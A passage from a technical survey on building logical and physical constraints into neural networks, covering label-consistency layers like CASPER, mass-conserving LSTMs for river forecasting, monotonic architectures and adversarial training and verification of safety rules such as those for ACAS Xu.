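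off ← (off + on) × (1 − p)

on ← off × p

where both right-hand sides use the old totals. The whole count takes fewer than 200 operations.

Two totals are enough because only the latest lamp affects the next one. When rules connect labels that are far apart, the circuit may need a separate total for every relevant combination of earlier values, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024) report in *KLay* that the circuit for adding two handwritten numbers has 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two digits and 1,015,867 for three.

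### Faster circuits on graphics processors

Graphics processors are fast when they apply the same operation to many numbers at once, but a compiled circuit is irregular, with each node using a few scattered others. Most software therefore evaluated the nodes one by one, and often ran faster on an ordinary processor.

KLay rearranges the circuit into layers, so that every node depends only on the layer just below it. Where a connection skips a layer, KLay inserts a node that passes the value unchanged. It also merges duplicate parts. The processor can then compute a whole layer at once by gathering the inputs and adding or multiplying them in groups.

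For a 12-by-12 Warcraft circuit with 1.1 million nodes, one forward and backward pass over 128 examples on a graphics processor took 18.9 seconds with the node-by-node method and 1.59 milliseconds with KLay. The neural network took 2.8 milliseconds, so the circuit was no longer the slow part. However, KLay can only speed up a circuit that has already been compiled, and compilation remains #P-hard. A better layout also doesn't help when the circuit is too large for memory.

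### Correcting labels in a fixed order

Some layers avoid counting and correct one label at a time. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) starts with rules such as "every shark is a fish". Its layer replaces the fish score with the larger of the shark and fish scores. If the network gives shark 0.9 and fish 0.3, the layer raises fish to 0.9, so any threshold that selects shark also selects fish.

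Training through this layer with ordinary cross-entropy can raise the score of a wrong label. Suppose a photograph shows a trout, and the network gives shark 0.3 and fish 0.1. The layer raises fish to 0.3 by copying the shark score, so raising the shark score reduces the loss on the fish label. It also increases the loss on the shark label, but by less. The derivative of the total loss with respect to the shark score is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3, or about −1.9, so gradient descent raises the shark score. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz changed the loss so that the shark score supports the fish label only when the photograph shows a shark. With this loss, training on the trout photograph lowers the shark score and raises the fish score.

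An extended version of the layer handles rules with exceptions, such as "if an image shows the abdomen, but not the middle or upper abdomen, it shows the lower abdomen". The rules must not form a cycle that includes a "not". The layer can then find the smallest set of labels to add in time proportional to the number of rules.

These layers are fast but model the relations between labels less fully than a semantic probabilistic layer. Ahmed and colleagues compared their probabilistic layer with the shark-and-fish kind on twelve datasets with label hierarchies. Both layers always obeyed the hierarchy, but the probabilistic layer got the complete set of labels right significantly more often on eleven of the datasets. On images of microalgae, it got every label right in 58.7% of cases, compared with 48.2% for the other layer.

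CCN+, a later extension, goes through the labels in a fixed order and clamps each score to the range that the earlier scores allow. For the traffic light, if red comes first, its score stays at 0.8 and green can be at most 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the layer predicts red alone. If green comes first, its score stays at 0.6 and red can be at most 0.4, so the layer predicts green alone. Both predictions obey the rule, but only one is correct. Rescaling the probabilities of whole combinations gives the same result regardless of label order.

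CCN+ also treats every output as a set of yes-or-no labels, so a digit from 0 to 9 needs ten labels. Problems with many such outputs quickly become too large.

### CASPER

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) introduced a layer of the same name that works directly with outputs that take one of several values. It too processes them in a fixed order, but early choices can leave a later output with no permitted value.

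Suppose a model for a road junction must predict, in order, whether pedestrians are crossing, whether cars are moving and what colour the cars' signal is. The rules are "if pedestrians are crossing, the signal is red" and "if cars are moving, the signal is green". Neither of the first two outputs breaks a rule by itself if it is "yes", but if both are "yes", no colour satisfies both rules.

CASPER prevents such dead ends by compiling the rules before training. It starts with the last output and looks for sets of rules that could together leave it no allowed value. It combines each set into a new rule about earlier outputs, a step called resolution. Here the new rule is "pedestrians are not crossing while cars are moving". It then does the same for the next-to-last output, and so on. When the model is used, every choice that obeys the compiled rules leaves at least one option for the next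 output.

If the network's most probable value is permitted, CASPER keeps it. Otherwise, it projects the probabilities towards the nearest set in which a permitted value is the most probable. Suppose the network gives the signal red 0.3, green 0.5 and amber 0.2, but only red is permitted. CASPER averages the probabilities of red and green, then adds a small margin to red and subtracts it from green, which gives red 0.405, green 0.395 and amber 0.2. This formula approximates the exact projection and can move some probabilities more than necessary, but Konathala and colleagues proved that both always select the permitted value with the highest raw probability.

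CASPER avoids #P-hard counting because it checks only which values are still possible, without computing how probable all their continuations are. The drawback is that it never revises an early choice. If it represented the traffic light as two outputs and decided the green output first, it would predict green alone, as CCN+ does.

### CASPER on Warcraft maps

Konathala and colleagues compared CASPER with other methods on Warcraft maps, allowing at most five seconds per training example. Scallop, DeepSoftLog and CTSketch, which approximate the logical computation, used the rules only in training. A path counted as optimal if no other path had a lower cost.

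| Method | 12×12 optimal | 12×12 valid | 30×30 optimal | 30×30 valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without rules | 59.7% | 62.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Scallop | 63.6% | 66.1% | timed out | timed out |
| DeepSoftLog | 65.1% | 68.3% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| CTSketch | 60.4% | 62.8% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| CCN+ | 74.2% | 100% | timed out | timed out |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
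| CASPER | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% | 100% |

On the large maps, CASPER was the only method that reliably produced valid paths, but only about one path in eight was optimal. About 40% were within 10% of optimal. In further tests, Konathala and colleagues found that the shortfall came from the network, which could not rank neighbouring routes accurately enough for any decoding method to recover the best one.

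Adding CASPER only after training worked almost as well as training with it, giving 78.3% optimal paths on the small maps and 11.5% on the large ones. An engineer can therefore add it to an existing model. Adding a numerical projection layer after training, by contrast, often made the results clearly worse. A network trained with CASPER and then used without it was about as unreliable as one trained without rules.

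The semantic probabilistic layer timed out on 12-by-12 maps, although Ahmed and colleagues had reported 78.2% exact matches on maps of that size. CASPER's exact-match rate was 73.9%. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but the time-out was probably due more to how the rules were encoded than to the size of the map.

The encoding also affects how long CASPER takes to compile its rules. Compilation time can grow in proportion to k^(w+1), where k is the largest number of values an output can take and w, the conflict width, is the largest number of earlier outputs that the compiled rules tie to any one output. With ten values, raising w from 1 to 8 raises this factor from 100 to a billion. With ordinary rules for paths, w grows with the size of the map. Konathala and colleagues therefore described the route as a sequence of steps between neighbouring cells, which has a width of 1.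 Such a route can revisit a cell, so a separate program removes the loops afterwards.

Even with this encoding, compiling the rules for the 30-by-30 grid took 32.1 hours and produced 2.8 gigabytes of data. Excluding in advance the cells that the route could not occupy at each step cut this to 16 minutes and 612 megabytes. These were cells too far from the start or the goal, and cells that the route could reach only in an odd number of steps when the step count was even, or the reverse. Finding a way to state the constraints that would compile took substantial engineering on these maps, although Konathala and colleagues describe CASPER as needing no problem-specific engineering beyond stating the constraints.

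### CASPER on digit sums and Sudoku

In another test, a model had to read a set of handwritten digits and predict their total, and the rule required the predicted digits to add up to that total. CASPER handled 1,024 digits, while CCN+ and the semantic probabilistic layer timed out at 16. With 16 digits, adding CASPER to a trained network raised the share of correct totals from 4.3% to 84.0%.

This gain is less impressive than it looks, because a program that added up the predicted digits would have done as well. The network classified 98.9% of digits correctly, so the chance of getting all 16 right was about 84%. Several of the approximate methods did add up the predicted digits, so their totals always matched their digits too. With 1,024 digits, CASPER's totals always matched its predicted digits but were correct in only 2.4% of cases. On a related task, adding two 100-digit numbers, its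 accuracy was 13.8%, compared with 28.0% for DeepSoftLog, which used a hand-designed procedure for carrying digits.

In Sudoku, every cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, and compiling the rules for the whole board was not feasible, so Konathala and colleagues applied CASPER separately to each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. This does not guarantee a valid board, because a correction in one row can create a duplicate in a column. CASPER got 66.0% of boards completely right, compared with 25.2% for CTSketch. When a conventional solver then completed the cells that another network had marked as unreliable, the scores rose to 84.7% for CASPER and 81.0% for CTSketch.

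CASPER does not handle continuous quantities such as megawatts. Konathala and colleagues also warn that users may overlook its mistakes because every output looks valid.

### Estimating the count

When exact counting takes too long, a program can estimate the total instead. The simplest method draws combinations at random from the network's probabilities and counts how many obey the rules. For the traffic light, a thousand draws would usually give an estimate within 0.03 of the true value, 0.52. But if permitted combinations are as rare as in ROAD-R, about one in 440,000, a thousand uniform draws would almost certainly include none and give no useful gradient. EXAL, one of several sampling methods that Marra and colleagues describe, builds its training signal by reweighting sampled combinations that satisfy the rules.

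Scallop keeps only the most probable ways to satisfy the rules. If it kept one for the traffic light, it would count only red, with probability 0.32, and miss the other cases, which total 0.20. The omitted cases also contribute nothing to the gradient.

A-NeSI trains a second neural network on simulated examples to predict the result of the count. Its estimates are quick to compute, but their accuracy varies with the task. In tests by Konathala and colleagues, A-NeSI got 27.8% of 16-digit totals right, compared with 84.5% for CASPER, but it did slightly better than CASPER at adding two 15-digit numbers.

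Another option is to stop the compiler early and use what it has found. The probability of the permitted combinations found so far is a lower bound on the total, and 1 minus the probability of the forbidden ones is an upper bound. Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen explain in AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) why a lower bound alone can mislead training. In the traffic light example, suppose the compiler has examined only the cases in which red is on. With r and g as the two outputs, the lower bound is r × (1 − g) = 0.32, which rises when r rises. The true total is 1 − r × g, which falls when r rises. Training on the lower bound would raise r when it should lower it. The upper bound is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52, which here is exact and has the correct gradient.

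Using both bounds limits how far the estimated gradient can be from the true one, but the estimate can still point in the wrong direction. Dierckx and her co-authors tested the method on Bayesian networks, which are probabilistic models without neural components. Results on new data were sometimes better with a single bound, but they varied much more.

Estimates of this kind usually don't guarantee that the output satisfies the rule. Scallop, DeepSoftLog, CTSketch and A-NeSI use them as a training signal, which makes the rule a soft constraint unless a separate program enforces it afterwards. Upper and lower bounds guarantee only that the true probability lies between them. Marra and colleagues consider approximations that need little computation suitable for guiding training, but note that certifying the outputs of a deployed system may need stronger guarantees and much more computation.

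### Where approximation does least harm

*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) compares three ways to save computation. A program can simplify each rule before combining it with others, compress the result as it combines them, or treat the rules as independent and multiply their probabilities.

Independence is the most common assumption and requires the least computation, but it can produce enormous errors. Sudoku has 810 rules of the form "these two cells differ". If every cell takes a random digit, each rule holds with probability 8/9. Treating the rules as independent gives (8/9)^810 × 9^81, or about 7 × 10³⁵ valid boards. The true number is about 6.67 × 10²¹, so the estimate is about 10¹⁴ times too high.

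Compressing the rules while combining them gave the most accurate counts. The study's method, APRICOT, stores a rule as a chain of small tables of numbers, called a tensor train. Multiplying two chains combines their rules exactly but makes the tables larger, so APRICOT shrinks them after some of the multiplications. This let it estimate the count for a full 9-by-9 Sudoku, which no existing exact compiler can handle. On harder problems in arithmetic and scene recognition, its probabilities were orders of magnitude more accurate than those calculated by assuming independence.

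After heavy compression, some Sudoku circuits gave nearly the right number of boards but could not reliably distinguish valid boards from invalid ones, a failure that a test of the total alone would have missed.

More accurate counting did not always improve learning. The independence assumption worked about as well as the more accurate methods when a model had to judge whether all the objects in a picture were different, or recognise and complete Sudoku boards. It did much worse on long additions, multiplication and counting the distinct objects in a picture. One hypothesis is that these tasks depend on intermediate values that are not labelled, such as the carry from one column of an addition to the next. If the program treats the columns as independent, it can take the same carry to be 1 in one column and 0 in the next, and the known answer then provides less information about the digits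 in the images. Some failures had another cause, as training failed to converge in nearly half of the arithmetic runs that assumed independence and in three of ten APRICOT runs on the task of counting distinct objects among 16.

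## Conservation laws and monotonicity built into the architecture

A monotonicity rule compares the outputs for two different inputs, so a layer that processes only one output at a time cannot enforce it. A conservation law over time connects the current output to everything that entered the system earlier, so the network has to keep a running balance. For both kinds of rule, designers change the computations throughout the network.

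### Networks that can only rise

Suppose a lender's network scores applicants, and a better payment record must never lower the score. Each layer of an ordinary network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum z through an activation function, usually ReLU, which returns max(0, z). If no weight is negative, raising an input cannot lower any of these sums, and ReLU never falls as z rises, so the final score cannot fall. To keep a weight positive during training, the software can store an unrestricted number v and use e^v as the weight. For an input that should lower the score, such as missed payments, the software first flips the input's sign. Inputs without a rule can have weights of either sign in the first layer, but all later weights must be non-negative.

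This design loses expressive power because a ReLU network with non-negative weights can only bend upwards, so each further step in an input raises the output by at least as much as the step before. Suppose the right scores for a poor, average and good payment record are 0, 8 and 10, so the first improvement matters more than the second. The network's best fit by squared error is the straight line 1, 6, 11. The restriction also applies to inputs without a rule, so the network cannot give its highest score to a middle value of any input.

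*Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2023) restores the missing shape by giving some units a mirrored activation, min(0, z), which bends downwards. With t = 0, 1 and 2 for the three payment records, the formula 8 + 2(t − 1) + 6 min(0, t − 1) gives 0, 8 and 10 using only positive weights.

Sill's network, which had the lowest test error on corporate bonds, combines planes with non-negative slopes into a function that can steepen or flatten as an input rises. It takes the largest value within each group of planes and then the smallest of the group results. Two groups of one plane each are enough here, since min(8t, 6 + 2t) also gives 0, 8 and 10 at t = 0, 1 and 2. With enough planes, the network can approximate any continuous function that rises in all its inputs. However, only one plane determines the output for a given applicant, so each training example adjusts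 only that plane.

A lattice is a table of learned values with interpolation between them. With payment record and income each scaled from 0 to 1, it has four corners:

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Poor record | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Good record | 0.6 | 0.9 |

An applicant halfway along both scales gets the average of the table's four values, 0.5. The score rises with the payment record because each value in the bottom row is higher than the one above it, and training only has to preserve those two inequalities. The table doubles in size with each added input, so 20 inputs need more than a million values. Deep lattice networks, which You, Ding and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore combine many small lattices that each use a few inputs.

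A newer method allows weights of either sign. In *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023) constrain a network g so that its slope in an input x stays between −λ and λ. They then output g + λx, whose slope is between 0 and 2λ, so the output never decreases as x increases. The designer has to choose λ, and if it is too small, the network cannot fit a steep relationship.

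The lost expressive power may matter little in practice. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) compared how well several designs predicted loan defaults. Networks with non-negative weights, Sill's design and a deep lattice network were all about 65% accurate.

### The mass-conserving LSTM

Unlike monotonicity, which fixes the direction of a response, a conservation law fixes a total. Researchers have tested such laws most thoroughly in river forecasting, by comparing networks with and without one on the same rivers.

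The usual network for predicting river flow is a long short-term memory network (LSTM). It processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, called cells, from each step to the next. At each step it computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each cell it keeps, how much new information it adds and how much it passes on. For river flow, the inputs are daily weather and fixed facts about the basin, the area that drains to a gauge. The cells have no physical units, so the network can predict more water leaving the basin than fell on it.

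Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, turned the cells into stores of water. If c lists the amounts in the stores and x is the day's rain, one step computes

m = R c + i x

outflow = o × m

new c = (1 − o) × m

where the last two lines apply to each store separately. The matrix R moves water between stores, and each of its columns adds up to 1, so moving water does not change the total. The entries of i also add up to 1 and divide the rain among the stores. The network gets these sums by normalising, for example with softmax. Each entry of o is the share that one store releases. Temperature, sunlight and the facts about the basin influence the gates but add no water.

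The following example has three stores and 10 mm of rain, with all amounts in millimetres over the basin. The upper soil passes 10% of its water to groundwater and 10% to the sink, and the rain is split 70%, 20% and 10%.

| | Upper soil | Groundwater | Sink | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | 20 | 60 | 0 | 80 |
| After moving water between stores | 16 | 62 | 2 | 80 |
| After adding the rain | 23 | 64 | 3 | 90 |
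| Share released | 20% | 5% | 50% | |
| Released | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 9.3 |
| Left in the store | 18.4 | 60.8 | 1.5 | 80.7 |

The predicted river flow is 4.6 + 3.2 = 7.8 mm. The sink represents evaporation and other unmeasured losses, and the forecast excludes the water it releases. The 80.7 mm left and the 9.3 mm released add up to 90 mm, and this total would be the same with any parameters. Training determines what the stores represent. In one basin, the total in four of the cells closely tracked the snowpack calculated by an established snow model, although the network had received no snow data.

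Enforcing conservation takes extra computing time. If the network recalculates R at every step, the work per step grows with the cube of the number of cells, compared with the square for an ordinary LSTM.

Conservation helped most in tasks where the conserved quantity was known exactly. Hoedt and colleagues trained an LSTM and a mass-conserving version of it to add two marked numbers in a list of 100, then tested both on lists of 1,000. The mean squared error was 0.727 for the LSTM and 0.009 for the mass-conserving version. When the networks predicted the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction, the error was 0.07 for the LSTM and 0.01 for the mass-conserving version.

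### The same rivers with and without conservation

Rain and river flow are harder to measure than the energy of a simulated pendulum. Hydrologists commonly score a forecast by its Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

efficiency = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the observed flow and its average)

A perfect forecast has an efficiency of 1, and one that always predicts the average flow has an efficiency of 0. On 447 American basins, Hoedt and colleagues found a median efficiency of 0.763 for the LSTM and 0.744 for the mass-conserving LSTM. The best of the traditional models, all of which conserve water, reached 0.676. The mass-conserving LSTM underestimated the highest 2% of flows by 14.7%, slightly less than the standard LSTM's 15.7%.

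The traditional models in these comparisons are mostly conceptual models, which represent a basin as a few connected stores with hand-written equations. In 2020, the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested a reason why they do worse than neural networks. They must account for all the recorded rain, and the record contains errors. Suppose 100 mm of rain falls, 60 mm evaporates and 40 mm reaches the river, but the record shows 120 mm of rain. A model that gets the evaporation right and conserves water will send 60 mm to the river, which is 50% too much. An LSTM can learn that the recorded rain produces less flow than that.

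Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested Beven's explanation with two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals differ. They trained an LSTM and a mass-conserving LSTM on records from 1999 to 2008 for all basins together, and fitted the conceptual Sacramento model to each basin separately. They tested all three on data from 1989 to 1999. If Beven's explanation accounted for the whole gap, the mass-conserving network would do about as badly as the Sacramento model.

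| Measure | Rainfall data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median efficiency | Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Median efficiency | NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Mutual information | Daymet | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Mutual information | NLDAS | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Frame and colleagues concluded that enforcing conservation appears to harm overall skill but explains only a small fraction of the gap between deep learning and conceptual models. The efficiency scores support this conclusion, since conservation accounts for 0.01 of the 0.12 gap with Daymet and none of the gap with NLDAS. The share is larger when measured by mutual information, which is how much a forecast reveals about the observed flow. By that measure, conservation accounts for 0.03 of the 0.07 gap with Daymet and 0.02 of the 0.05 gap with NLDAS. Even these figures may overstate the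 harm, because the two networks also differ in other ways, such as how they handle unmeasured losses. By either measure, most of the gap must come from the Sacramento model's other equations.

The results also show that networks can learn to correct a biased rainfall record. With Daymet, the Sacramento model predicted too much flow across the eastern United States, which suggests that Daymet overstates the rain there. But both networks did better with Daymet than with NLDAS, so Daymet was more useful once a model could adjust for its bias.

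A mass-conserving LSTM handles too much recorded rain more easily than too little, because it can send a surplus to its sink but cannot create missing water. If 100 mm of snow falls on a mountain basin and 80 mm reaches the river, but the gauges catch only 70 mm, no setting of the parameters can reproduce the flow year after year. The clearest bias in this experiment was toward too much recorded rain, which the sink can absorb, so the experiment is a weaker test of what happens when gauges miss rain.

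### Floods larger than any in the training data

Conservation might be expected to help most in floods unlike any the network has seen, because an ordinary LSTM can "forget" excess water, while a mass-conserving one has to store or release it. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) tested this on 498 basins in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*. They trained the models only on years whose peak flow was of a size reached at least once every five years on average, and tested them on years with larger floods. They also included the National Water Model, a detailed simulation that the US weather agency runs.

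In the first results, the mass-conserving LSTM did worse than the standard LSTM in years with large floods. Median efficiency in those years was 0.81 for the standard LSTM, 0.77 for the mass-conserving version and 0.66 for the Sacramento model. With an ordinary split of the years, the two networks were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.72.

The team then found a mistake in its code, which split the training and test years incorrectly by starting each year on 10 January instead of 1 October. *Corrigendum to "Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events"* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) gives the corrected results, in which the errors of all three models grew at a similar rate as floods became rarer. Both networks still outperformed the Sacramento model on every measure. The National Water Model had the smallest errors for floods expected less than once in 25 years, but its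 developers had calibrated it separately, without holding back extreme years, so the comparison is not fair. The correction does not restate the scores of 0.81 and 0.77, so they are weak evidence that conservation makes predictions of extreme floods worse, though there is no sign that it improves them.

Frame and colleagues gave a general reason to expect little benefit from constraints. A constraint can only remove functions that a network could otherwise represent, so it helps only if it guides training to a better function. With decades of records from hundreds of rivers, training may find a good function without that guidance.

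### Few records, no gauge or a warmer climate

The argument against building in conservation is weaker when data are scarce. *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network* tested networks that each learned from a single basin. With three years of training data, conservation made the results more stable across random starting points in 450 basins, or 85%. It also improved forecasts in 67% of basins when the networks trained on the driest years and predicted the wettest. One referee objected that an LSTM needs data from many basins to work well, so the unconstrained network was a weak baseline. The objection limits how far the results apply to large forecasting systems, but a local agency may have only one river's records. A follow-up, *Robustness of the long short-term memory network in rainfall-runoff prediction*, was later withdrawn.

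When a river has no gauge, and so no flow records of its own, an LSTM can still learn from other rivers. Frame and colleagues cite earlier work in which LSTMs predicted flow in rivers absent from their training data better than conceptual models fitted to those rivers' own records. A physical constraint meant to make up for missing local records therefore has to improve on an already strong baseline.

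The case for constraints is stronger when predicting flow in a warmer climate, because no river records exist for those conditions. Wi and Steinschneider (2022), in *Assessing the Physical Realism of Deep Learning Hydrologic Model Projections*, found that an LSTM trained on 15 basins could predict more annual flow under strong warming, which is misleading because warmer air evaporates more water. An LSTM trained on more than 500 basins responded more realistically, so varied data again partly substituted for a constraint.

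A later study by Wi and Steinschneider (2024), *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, suggests that conserving water is not enough by itself, because the conservation law fixes the total but not how much goes to the air and how much to the river. The study compared three deep learning models with three process-based models, which simulate a basin's physical processes, using two estimates of how much water the air could take up under warming. A realistic model should lose less water with the lower estimate. The process-based models did, but the plain LSTM still lost implausibly large amounts, and the mass-conserving LSTM hardly responded to the choice of estimate. A version that also tied evaporation to the air's demand behaved much more like the process-based models.

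### HydroTuring

Efficiency scores can stay high even when a model grossly violates conservation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HydroTuring*, fitted two simple models to the same artificial flow record. One conserved water and scored 0.97. The other had a hidden loss of 15% of its water and still scored 0.93, well above the 0.75 rated very good under a common guideline.

They therefore built a benchmark of 37 tests, called probes, for the conservation of mass, energy and momentum. Each probe generates new weather, often changes one input, and checks whether the model's response is physically possible. They calibrated the probes on 18 reference models with exact physics, which had to pass, and 59 with deliberate faults, which had to fail.

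One of the models they evaluated was a publicly released LSTM related to a global flood-forecasting system. It reports only flow, so just 11 of the probes could score it. It passed five. It did not react to a storm before the storm arrived, for example, and a wet basin produced more runoff than a dry one. It failed these six:

| Change to the input | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest storm made up to ten times larger | At least 10% of the added rain runs off | 7% |
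| Same weather in hourly instead of daily steps | Total flow changes by at most 10% of the rain | 73.8% |
| Two years without rain | Flow declines | Steady flow of 0.3 mm a day |
| Air 3°C warmer or cooler | Flow changes by at least 0.10 mm per mm of change in evaporative demand | 0.088 |
| Snow falls as rain | Total flow changes by at most 5% of that rain | 8.4% |
| Extra storm of 120 mm | Flow is not lower on any later day | Lower by 0.18 mm a day |

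Some of these failures may reflect unfamiliar inputs more than bad physics, because the basin was invented and the LSTM had to use substitutes for several of its usual inputs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark cannot always distinguish the two causes. The hourly failure occurs because the network has no input for the length of a time step and treats each hourly rate as a full day's rain.

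The 22 traditional, process-based models passed 76% of the probes on which they could be scored, about the same as the seven AI-based models, which passed 74%. No model broke the limit on long-term water balance. In most failures, a model responded wrongly to a changed input or put more water in a store than it could hold.

Conserving mass guarantees little else about a model's behavior. Five versions of a network called the mass-conserving perceptron, saved at different points in training, all closed the water balance to within 0.001% of the rain, but each failed two to six other tests. In one version, adding rain reduced the flow.

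The three-store example shows how that can happen. Suppose one more millimetre of rain also changes the gates, so that groundwater releases 4% of its water instead of 5%. The upper soil now releases 4.74 mm and groundwater 2.57 mm, so the river gets 7.31 mm instead of 7.8 mm. The model still conserves water, but more rain has produced less flow. Preventing this would require a monotonicity constraint as well.

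### Weather and climate models

Small conservation errors matter more in long simulations. Frame and colleagues doubt that conservation improves river forecasts, but they consider it necessary in models of the whole Earth, where unexplained losses in each basin could eventually deplete the water in the global cycle. Exact accounting is also easier for the atmosphere than for a river basin, because the total mass of dry air is practically constant and a model can conserve it without relying on rain gauges.

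WeatherBench 2, a standard benchmark for AI weather models, scores forecasts against observations and reconstructions of past weather but, as Li and colleagues point out, does not test whether they obey physical laws. In *Improving AI Weather Prediction Models Using Global Mass and Energy Conservation Schemes*, Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025) added corrections that conserve dry air, water and energy to a version of the weather model FuXi. Their water correction rescales precipitation. If evaporation adds 30 units of water to the air and the air's store of water grows by 1, then 29 must fall as rain or snow. If the network predicts 27, the correction multiplies precipitation everywhere by 29/27, an increase of about 7%.

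The corrected model obeyed the conservation laws and forecast better, especially at longer range. Rainfall forecasts improved most, because the original model had predicted light rain too often. This is the opposite of the result for rivers, and a plausible reason is the difference in data quality. FuXi trains on a complete reconstruction of the atmosphere, whereas a river model has to balance recorded rainfall against gauged flow without measurements of evaporation.

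A global correction does not ensure that rain falls in the right place or that the model responds correctly to a change in climate. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI climate model that exactly conserves the global totals of dry air and moisture. The model runs stably for as long as its users want and reproduces the warming of the past 80 years. But when the researchers changed sea temperature and carbon dioxide separately, its responses were not entirely realistic.

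## Rules that must hold for every input in a region

A monotonic architecture obeys its rule for every possible input, but designers have such architectures for only a few kinds of rule. Many other safety requirements have the form

for every input x: if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds

Here P describes a region of inputs, usually by a lower and an upper limit on each input variable, and Q restricts the network's output f(x) within that region. Engineers can train an ordinary network to follow such a rule and then try to prove that the rule holds.

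### A rule for two aircraft

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored the advice for every situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

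Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten rules for these networks. In words, the third is that if the intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". As inequalities, P is

1,500 ≤ distance ≤ 1,800 feet

−0.06 ≤ direction ≤ 0.06 radians

relative heading ≥ 3.10 radians (3.14 is exactly head-on)

own speed ≥ 980 and intruder speed ≥ 960 feet per second

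and Q is

lowest of the four turn scores < score of "clear of conflict"

Testing individual inputs cannot prove this rule, because the region contains infinitely many of them. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues consider insufficient as proof. A grid of 1.5 million points over five inputs has only about 17 values per input, and the network can give bad advice between them. If 1.5 million random points contained no violation, we could be 95% confident that violations fill less than about two millionths of the region. A part that small can still matter, because real encounters are not spread evenly over the region.

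### Searching for the worst violation

Random points rarely land in a small pocket of violations, but a gradient can guide a search towards one. The program holds the parameters fixed and computes how the rule loss, which it gets from a differentiable logic such as DL2, changes with the input. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random point x′ in the region.
2. Move x′ a small step in the direction that raises the rule loss, and clip it back into the region if it has left: x′ ← clip[x′ + α ∇ rule loss], where α is the step size.
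3. Repeat step 2 a set number of times, restart from other random points, and keep the x′ with the largest rule loss.
4. Add the rule loss at that point, times a penalty weight, to the prediction loss, and update the network's parameters.

The search has to start again after each update, because the worst violation may then be at a different input. Steps 1 to 3 are called projected gradient descent, and researchers also use them to attack trained networks.

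The inner search greatly increases the computation needed for training. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training update. With 20 steps and 30 restarts, the program runs 600 steps per training example before each parameter update. A graphics processor can run the restarts in parallel, but the steps within each restart have to run in order.

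### Digits and a gliding drone

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, ran this loop on the MNIST digits with 20 steps and 30 restarts. The rule was that changing each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, must not change any output by more than 0.05.

| Training | Accuracy | Rule met on random changes | Rule met under attack |
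|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.30% | 85.64% | 0.49% |
| With DL2 | 96.96% | 98.08% | 92.38% |
| With fuzzy logic | 86.27% | 99.15% | 92.18% |

The first row shows that random tests can be very misleading, because the ordinary network met the rule on most random changes, yet the attack found a violation for almost every image. DL2 raised compliance under attack to 92.38% but lowered accuracy by 2.34 percentage points. Flinkow and colleagues used test results to choose the best of the last ten passes through the data, which probably makes the results for all three networks look slightly better than they should.

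The second test used a controller for a gliding drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The network receives six measurements of the drone's motion and position and shifts the drone's centre of mass to keep it on a straight descending path. The search used 80 restarts of 50 steps each, or 4,000 passes.

| Rule | Met under attack, ordinary training | Met under attack, with DL2 | Prediction error with DL2 |
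|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the path: pitch down | 34.4% | 98.4% | 1.8 times as large |
| Near the path at a suitable angle: moderate output | 0% | 95.3% | 2.9 times |
| Just above the path, fast and pitching down quickly: pitch up | 0% | 95.3% | 3.4 times |
| Near the path: output changes only gradually | 0% | 71.9% | 5.1 times |

The ordinary controller's typical error was about 3% of the output's full range, and the third and last rule raised it to about 15%. Fuzzy logic achieved 93.8% compliance with that rule, but with six times the original error. The ordinary controller broke the rule on every random sample too, so the rule may conflict with the training data, which would make some extra error unavoidable. All the compliance figures are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each comes from only 64 test cases.

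The method also requires a region with constant limits on each input. The drone's designers originally wrote rules in which its height limit depended on its horizontal position, and Flinkow and colleagues could not express such a region as a box.

### How a verifier proves a rule

A failed attack does not prove that a rule holds. The attack follows the gradient to increase the rule loss, and it can stop at a local maximum where the rule still holds even though a violation exists elsewhere in the region. A verifier has to account for every point in the region.

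Take a network with one input x between 0 and 2 and the output

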